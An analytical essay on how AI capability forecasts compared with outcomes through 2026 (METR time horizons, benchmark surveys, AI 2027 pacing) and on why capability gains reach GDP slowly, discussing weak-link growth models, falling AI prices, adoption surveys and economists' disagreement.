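In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra didn't take the exact figure literally, but the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours. She no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and her new guess was over 100 hours. Growing from 12 hours to 100 between February and December requires doubling about every 3.5 months, so she had moved to the faster trend.

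METR's original tasks already showed the faster trend in January for models released since 2024. An AI researcher quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) preferred the newer trend because very short tasks are hard to time accurately, which makes the older figures unreliable. The researcher planned on task length doubling every four months, which would take it from five hours to about 48 hours by the end of 2026.

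Cotra still had good reason to give the older trend some weight, because the newer one rested on fewer models and a burst of fast growth can fade. A forecast between the two rates will look too slow if the faster rate continues and too fast if growth returns to the slower one. The forecast may also be hard to score, since the final result lies beyond what METR can measure reliably.

### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

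Cotra came third out of 421 people in a survey on AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the survey's median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; the human baseline is 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
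| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(The first, second and fifth starting scores include OpenAI's o3, which some participants hadn't yet heard about.)

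These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, although they answered about half a year before the LEAP experts, who were nine points too low. Most of them already expected very fast progress, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They also started from a higher score, because OpenAI had reported 24% for o3, while LEAP's question gave Epoch AI's own figure of 19% for a different model. The starting score mattered a great deal. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that by the end of 2024, o3 had already beaten the median forecast for the end of 2025 among participants who answered before the o3 announcement.

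The best-known aggressive forecast is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated in August that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, a development that takes 12 months in the scenario would take 16.

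The group's first assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), had put the pace at about 65%. The rise doesn't necessarily mean AI caught up, because the August figure leaves out some older predictions. One of these was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. During 2025 the group came to expect slower progress, but the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

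Company leaders have usually predicted advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures include predictions that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code and be smarter than any human. The site selects the most prominent claims, so it probably makes leaders look worse than a full record would. Todd suggests that if leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. The head of Google DeepMind was about that accurate when he said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, within a year or a year and a half. OpenAI was the first to solve one, Navier–Stokes, 20 months after he made the prediction.

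Forecasts of AI's economic effects have been more accurate than forecasts of its capabilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and it hasn't had one.

### Why so many were too slow

A forecast can be too low because the forecaster made a mistake, or because AI progressed in a way that nothing in the earlier data suggested. To tell these apart, we can check what a simple rule, such as continuing the latest trend, would have predicted from the data available at the time. If the rule would have done well, the forecaster could have done better, but if it would have failed too, the trend probably changed.

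| Explanation | What it should look like | Best example |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | Forecasts near a straight line, with errors even when people know the growth rate | Perhaps the public's time-horizon forecast |
| Hedging between an old and a new rate | Forecasts between the two trends that rise as evidence builds up | Cotra in January 2026, Todd in early 2025 |
| Misreading low benchmark scores | Large errors when scores start near the bottom, small ones in the middle | LiveCodeBench Pro |
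| Reluctance to state extreme numbers | Bolder answers when people reply anonymously or for money | None clear |
| Expecting a slowdown | Forecasts that fall below a straight line | LEAP experts on FrontierMath |
| A real change of trend | Simple rules fail as well | MATH in 2022 |

Exponential growth bias is common in laboratory studies, but the forecasts of experts and superforecasters show little sign of it. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, one panelist predicts that self-driving cars will provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The panel's estimate for late 2024 was 0.27%, and doubling that every year gives exactly his figures. The public's median of 3 hours for the time horizon is consistent with the bias, but it's also a round number close to the experts' answer. A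 direct test would be to give panelists the savings questions that psychologists use and check whether those who do badly on them also forecast slower AI progress.

Hedging fits Cotra's case best, and Todd says that his own early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. If hedging were the only cause, forecasts should miss in both directions over many independent questions. These questions aren't independent, because the same models raised the scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks, so a dozen low forecasts may reflect a single wrong judgement about the growth rate. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show how well calibrated its forecasters are.

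The 2025 survey gives some support to Todd's other explanation, that people misread low scores. Its participants' forecasts were too low for OSWorld and Cybench, which started at 24.5% and 35%, and too high for SWE-bench Verified, which started at 72%. But their forecast for FrontierMath, which started at 24%, was right. An experiment could test the explanation by showing some forecasters percentages and others the logarithm of the odds. Misreading can't explain the LEAP experts' later FrontierMath forecasts, because someone who treated every percentage point as equal would have continued the straight line and forecast higher scores.

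There is little evidence that forecasters avoided extreme numbers. The superforecasters gave an Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, which was extreme but far too low. However, Cotra mentions some social pressure. After she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, other forecasters, including some who generally expected faster progress, told her that this seemed a bit high.

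Forecasts have been too slow partly because the trends themselves changed, especially over longer periods. A comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on older forecasting models by Cotra and another researcher, Davidson. According to the retrospective, the models were close on spending and the price of computing but far too low on algorithmic progress, which ran at 200% a year. The time horizon also began growing faster after 2023, but that doesn't excuse the panel's forecast in spring 2026, when the faster trend was two years old.

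None of these explanations fits the 2054 estimate very well, because there was no trend in Millennium problems to extend. The researchers had to guess how far AI was from a threshold, and they greatly overestimated the distance.

### Whether scoring checkable tasks biases the verdict

Most of the forecasts that were too low concern tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Forecasting contests favour these tasks because the results are clear, but AI also improves fastest on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says experts disagree about whether the gains will extend beyond maths and programming. It also warns that benchmark tasks may overstate progress on real software work.

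Forecasters have also been too slow on some less clear-cut questions. Participants in the 2025 survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the help its models could give with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. They also underestimated revenue by nearly half, and revenue depends on customers finding AI worth paying for. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. By July 2026 the institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, though the margins of error were wide.

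The AI 2027 scenario predicted that AI would speed up its own development more than it has so far. Its authors found that progress on this measure was further behind schedule than on most others, mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as quickly as people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures are the main evidence against his view.

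The same forecast can be too low for some tasks and too high for others. Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was too low for METR's software tasks. But OpenAI's figures for its researchers' own work imply that its agents had a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours in November 2026, so for that work the forecast would have been about ten times too high.

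## Why capability growth shows up late in the economy

AI's effects on output and employment have so far been small, as most forecasters expected, even though its capabilities have grown faster than they predicted. Economic growth is an average over everything a country produces, so a small part of the economy can grow very fast without raising overall growth much.

### A small sector that doubles every year

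A sector adds to the growth of the whole economy in proportion to its size. Write s for its share of output, g₁ for its own growth rate and g₂ for the growth rate of everything else:

growth of the economy = s · g₁ + (1 − s) · g₂

The first term is the sector's contribution. Suppose a sector makes up 0.5% of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows 2% a year.

| Year | Sector's growth | Its contribution, in percentage points | Growth of the whole economy |
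|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 100% | 1.0 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 1.9 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 100% | 3.7 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 6.9 | 8.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 12.7 | 14.5% |
| 7 | 100% | 22.2 | 23.8% |

The first two years would look like ordinary good years, even though the sector quadruples in that time. The economy then accelerates because the faster-growing part comes to dominate the total, which is also why the AI companies' combined revenue accelerated.

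By the end of year seven the sector is 36% of the economy, and one more doubling would take it past half. It may run short of customers, electricity or workers long before that. If customers have all they want at the end of year five, when the sector is about 13% of the economy, economic growth peaks at 8.8% and drops back to about 2% the year after.

### Falling prices hold the share down

The share in the formula is a share of spending, so it depends on prices as well as quantities. If a sector's output doubles every year while its price halves, people spend the same amount on it. Its share stays near 0.5%, it adds about half a percentage point to growth every year, and growth doesn't accelerate as it does in the table. If the price falls faster, the share shrinks.

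Computing power has grown far faster than the economy. A desktop machine now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, according to an article by the Stanford economist Chad Jones, summarised in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026). But income per person kept growing about 2% a year, as it had since 1870, which multiplies it by 2.7 over 50 years. Jones's slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show that information technology's share of US value added has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% since 1985.

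The economist William Baumol noticed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up more of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

AI prices are falling even faster than computer prices did. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) treats American AI as an island economy that imports electricity and labour and exports answers. It estimates that this economy produced about $250 billion of output in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines, and that the figure had grown 145% in a year. Adjusted for quality, output grew about 2,600%, or 27-fold. Dividing the 2.45-fold growth in dollar value by 27 implies that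 the price of a given amount of AI fell by about 91%.

Spending still more than doubled, so AI's share of the economy, roughly 0.8% in 2025, is rising, unlike that of computers. Four more years of 145% growth would raise AI's output to about $9 trillion, around 30% of today's US economy, so either that rate will fall fairly soon or the economy will change a great deal.

Little of the 27-fold rise appears in gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output. Businesses buy most AI to produce other goods and services, and GDP counts only the final ones. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed into final products, the gains would have added two percentage points to US growth in 2024 and four in 2025. They present this as an upper bound. Their quality adjustment relies partly on benchmark scores, whose link to economic value is uncertain.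 They don't claim that official statistics currently miss enough AI output to change the headline figures much.

### Levels before growth rates

Some people in the AI industry expect the economy to grow very fast soon. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several such predictions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for an economy that doubles in a year during the 2030s.

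Moll and Imas suggest starting with a different question, which is how much richer people will be in 15 years. If the answer is m times as rich, the yearly growth rate is

g = m^(1/15) − 1

Being twice as rich takes 4.7% a year, and being ten times as rich takes 16.6%.

| Growth per year | Income after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
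| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times |
| 100% | about 33,000 times | about a billion times |

After a slow start, growth must be faster to reach the same income by the same date. If income grows 2% a year for the first five years, it must then grow 6.1% a year for the next ten to double by year 15, or 25% a year to rise tenfold.

Moll and Imas expect that most people would arrive at lower growth rates this way than if asked for a rate directly. They are probably right, but exponential growth bias could produce the same result. Someone who believes in 10% growth but ignores compounding will say that people will be 2.5 times as rich in 15 years, instead of 4.2 times. Converting 2.5 back into a growth rate gives only 6.3%. The conversion is a good way to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent, but if they aren't, it doesn't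 show which one is wrong.

### Five things that would have to go right

Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows explosive growth. In a textbook economy, more machines add less and less output unless there are more workers to use them. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears and

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

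If an economy invests a quarter of its output, produces 60 cents of output a year per dollar of machines, and loses 5% of its machines to wear each year, it grows 10% a year for as long as those numbers stay the same. Moll and Imas list five assumptions that would all have to be true for double-digit growth to come soon.

Gains in AI capability show up late because automation must first be fast and cover the whole economy. Jones points out that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. A company that buys an AI model still has to reorganise its work around the model, and automating physical jobs also requires robots.

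For AI's growing capabilities to show up in the economy, people must also keep spending heavily on the things it automates. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value because another person provides them. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that as machine-made goods become cheap, people will spend more of their income on relational goods. If so, a growing share of the economy will be work that AI can't speed up.

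The third assumption is that someone buys the extra output and firms invest in producing it. Workers who lose their jobs to AI have less to spend. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas finds that this drop in spending is unlikely to make the economy shrink but could push AI-driven growth towards the low end of current forecasts. Investment matters just as much, as the equation above suggests. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which the same automation leads to annual growth of either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds.

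Fourth, AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy economic value. Attacks can stop production, and fear of them can lead firms to keep AI out of their most important systems.

The last assumption is that AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively. There is evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, but explosive progress across the economy would also need research to speed up in medicine, energy and manufacturing, where experiments take time and use physical equipment.

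If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 17%. But AI good enough to automate research would also automate much else, so the assumptions aren't independent and the true chance would be higher. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be more than twice the usual rate.

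Moll has also bet against explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level recorded a year or more earlier. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, so it would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20%, and could take the bet without thinking such growth likely.

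The bet's outcome depends heavily on its deadline. In the earlier example, the economy's growth first exceeds 15% in year seven, which is 2033 if the sector made up 0.5% of output in 2026. If the sector had started half as large, its backers would lose the bet by about a year, even though they were right about its growth rate.

### How weak links limit the gains

The second assumption has the most developed theory behind it. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold, although most of its other parts worked. Economists use the accident to illustrate weak links, which are parts of a process that hold back the whole however good the other parts become.

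A standard formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose AI does a share s of all work at no cost and in unlimited amounts, while the rest of the work stays as it was. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the economy can substitute one kind of work for another. If σ is zero, the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. The formula applies when σ is below 1.

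| Share of work AI does for free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so even unlimited free software would add little. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. This matches the table's result for σ = 0.2, while at σ = 0.5 the gain would be 100%. The formula leaves out the output of displaced workers who move into the remaining jobs, which would raise the gain further.

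When tasks are hard to substitute for one another (low σ), automating the first half of the economy adds little to output, and nearly all of the gain comes from automating the last tenth. Jones writes that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly". AI could therefore take over more and more work for years with only modest effects on GDP.

### The case for double-digit growth

Explosive growth doesn't necessarily require AI to do everything. In Epoch AI's model of the economy, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating closer to 50% to 70% of them. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the researchers were surprised by how early the acceleration came.

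The weak-link formula can also produce growth of about 20% a year for a short time. With σ at 0.5, automating 30% of the work raises output by 43%. That adds 1.8% a year if it is spread over 20 years, but 20% a year if it happens in two. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly automation spreads, since even a limited gain produces very high growth if it arrives quickly enough.

Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, takes this side against Jones and his co-author Christopher Tonetti. In the fastest scenario in their paper, growth rises to 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. Jones and Tonetti's more cautious results suggest, according to Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, that output will be 4% higher by 2040, or about 0.3% of extra growth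 a year, and that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

Korinek and McKelvey argue that the history of computers may be a poor guide to AI's effect on the economy. Better chips made workers more productive, but a person still had to use them, and that limited the gains. AI could replace that person. It would then compete on price with human workers instead of with last year's AI, so its price might fall more slowly, and growth that falling prices had hidden could appear in GDP quite suddenly.

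This is the strongest argument against projecting the last 150 years forward, but it depends on AI replacing people in most kinds of work, including physical work. As long as important jobs still need people, the old limit remains, even if it applies to fewer and fewer tasks.

### Adoption and profits in 2026

So far, most American firms don't use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used it from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed, citing a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that the share was just over 21% in the second quarter.

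Earlier Census figures were much lower, but part of the rise comes from a change in the survey question. The Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and since November 2025 it has asked whether they use it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption rose 68% in the year to September 2025, before the question changed.

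The figure also depends on what one counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026, but these firms accounted for 32% of employment, because large companies use it more. In another survey that Allen cites, 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. None of these numbers measures how much work the AI does, and a firm that uses a chatbot for marketing emails counts the same as one that has reorganised around AI.

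Firms don't seem to have underestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. In late 2023, they expected the share of firms using it to rise by more than a quarter within six months, but it rose 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it six months later, which was almost exactly right. Their forecasts were too high at first and then accurate, unlike most forecasts of AI's capabilities.

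Companies' use of AI has grown more than its contribution to their profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Eighty per cent of those who used AI at work said it had made them more productive. But only 37% of respondents said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year before, although more organisations were using AI widely.

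A yes-or-no question can't show gains that grow within the same companies. If AI's contribution to a firm's profit rises from 1% to 4%, the firm answers yes in both years. But the share reporting a large effect, at least 5% of profit, was also flat at about 6%. Competition may explain some of this, because when every firm in an industry cuts its costs with the same tool, customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices.

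Individual gains also shrink when averaged over a whole economy. If 40% of workers use AI and it makes each of them 5% more productive, output rises by 2%. Over three years, that adds less than 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. AI could therefore help people every day while national growth figures hardly change.

AI's clearest effect on GDP comes from building it rather than using it. Estevao writes in *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) that AI investment accounts for a large share of US growth, which would otherwise have been markedly weaker. Geo News reported a similar view from the International Monetary Fund in October (*IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%*, 2026). But building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside turns out to be useful. Korinek and McKelvey note that overall US growth has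 stayed moderate and productivity has barely risen.

### Institutions as the limit

Even AI that can do a job well may change little until organisations adapt. In the November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, so their argument doesn't depend on a slowdown in the technology.

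Narayanan gave an example in a September note on the Substack account aisnakeoil. A year earlier, many people expected software output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point. They release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off, and the companies still need their engineers.

The note distinguishes automating tasks from automating a whole process. Once people understand a task well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI. The work between those tasks remains, and it is essential but hard to write down. Narayanan therefore predicts that even full automation of the tasks in most cognitive jobs won't produce a sudden change. Research has a similar problem, since individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If everyone uses similar models, their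 ideas may also become more alike.

In the weak-link formula, this means s stays below 100%. The software example supports that so far, but it covers about a year, and companies may not have reorganised yet. AI could also learn to do some of the work in between. Narayanan calls the precedent a default expectation rather than a guarantee, which seems right for evidence this recent.

### Why the two sides don't converge

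Forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. After 15 years, the lowest forecast would make the economy 1.5% larger than it would otherwise be, and the highest would make it roughly 50 times larger. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast is at the low end, argues that AI will affect only about 5% of output because it learns easily checked tasks quickly but struggles with work such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers.

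Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) cites forecasts that the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) collected. Almost all economists expect AI's effect to be below 3% a year, while almost all AI insiders expect much more.

More discussion hasn't brought forecasters closer to agreement. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 5% and the experts' was 25%. Participants then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting what the other group would say. The experts' median stayed at 25% but the superforecasters' fell to 2.5%, which widened the gap from fivefold to tenfold. In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent 20 to 80 hours each over two months learning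 to summarise the opposing case to the other side's satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

The Asterisk essay, whose author is on the sceptical side, attributes the disagreement to weak arguments. Jones and Tonetti's model gives growth above 20% under some assumptions and growth at the usual rate under others, so both sides can accept the model and keep their opinions. People then fall back on beliefs they formed long before they thought about AI.

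MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers from 2024, one by Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula but with different inputs, so their forecasts are very different.

New data on AI spending could settle more than further debate. If spending keeps more than doubling while prices fall steeply, AI will soon be too large a part of the economy to follow the same pattern as computers. If spending levels off while AI models keep improving, that would support the economists who expect weak links to hold growth back.

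### Two mistakes about speed

GDP is a very poor way to check whether AI has stopped improving, as people sometimes conclude when they see little change around them. Suppose the sector in the first table had stopped doubling after one year and grown 2% a year after that. The economy would have grown 2% in the second year instead of 3%, a difference that a rise in oil prices or a cut in interest rates could easily hide. Profits are also a poor check, because they depend on competition and on how firms organise their work as well as on what the models can do.

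The opposite mistake is to expect the economy to grow as fast as AI's capabilities. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 228% a year, but that doesn't mean GDP will grow at the same rate. For that to happen, the capabilities would first have to produce output that people will pay for, and that output would then have to make up a large part of the economy. A forecast in 1970 that incomes would grow as fast as computing power would have been too high by a factor of tens of millions.

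Moll and Imas think AI insiders may make this second mistake because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. An engineer at a company whose revenue grows tenfold a year has little daily contact with the hospitals, building sites and schools where growth is slow. People who work in those places can make the first mistake for the same reason. A hospital manager may be right that AI has barely changed the hospital, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how quickly the models are improving.
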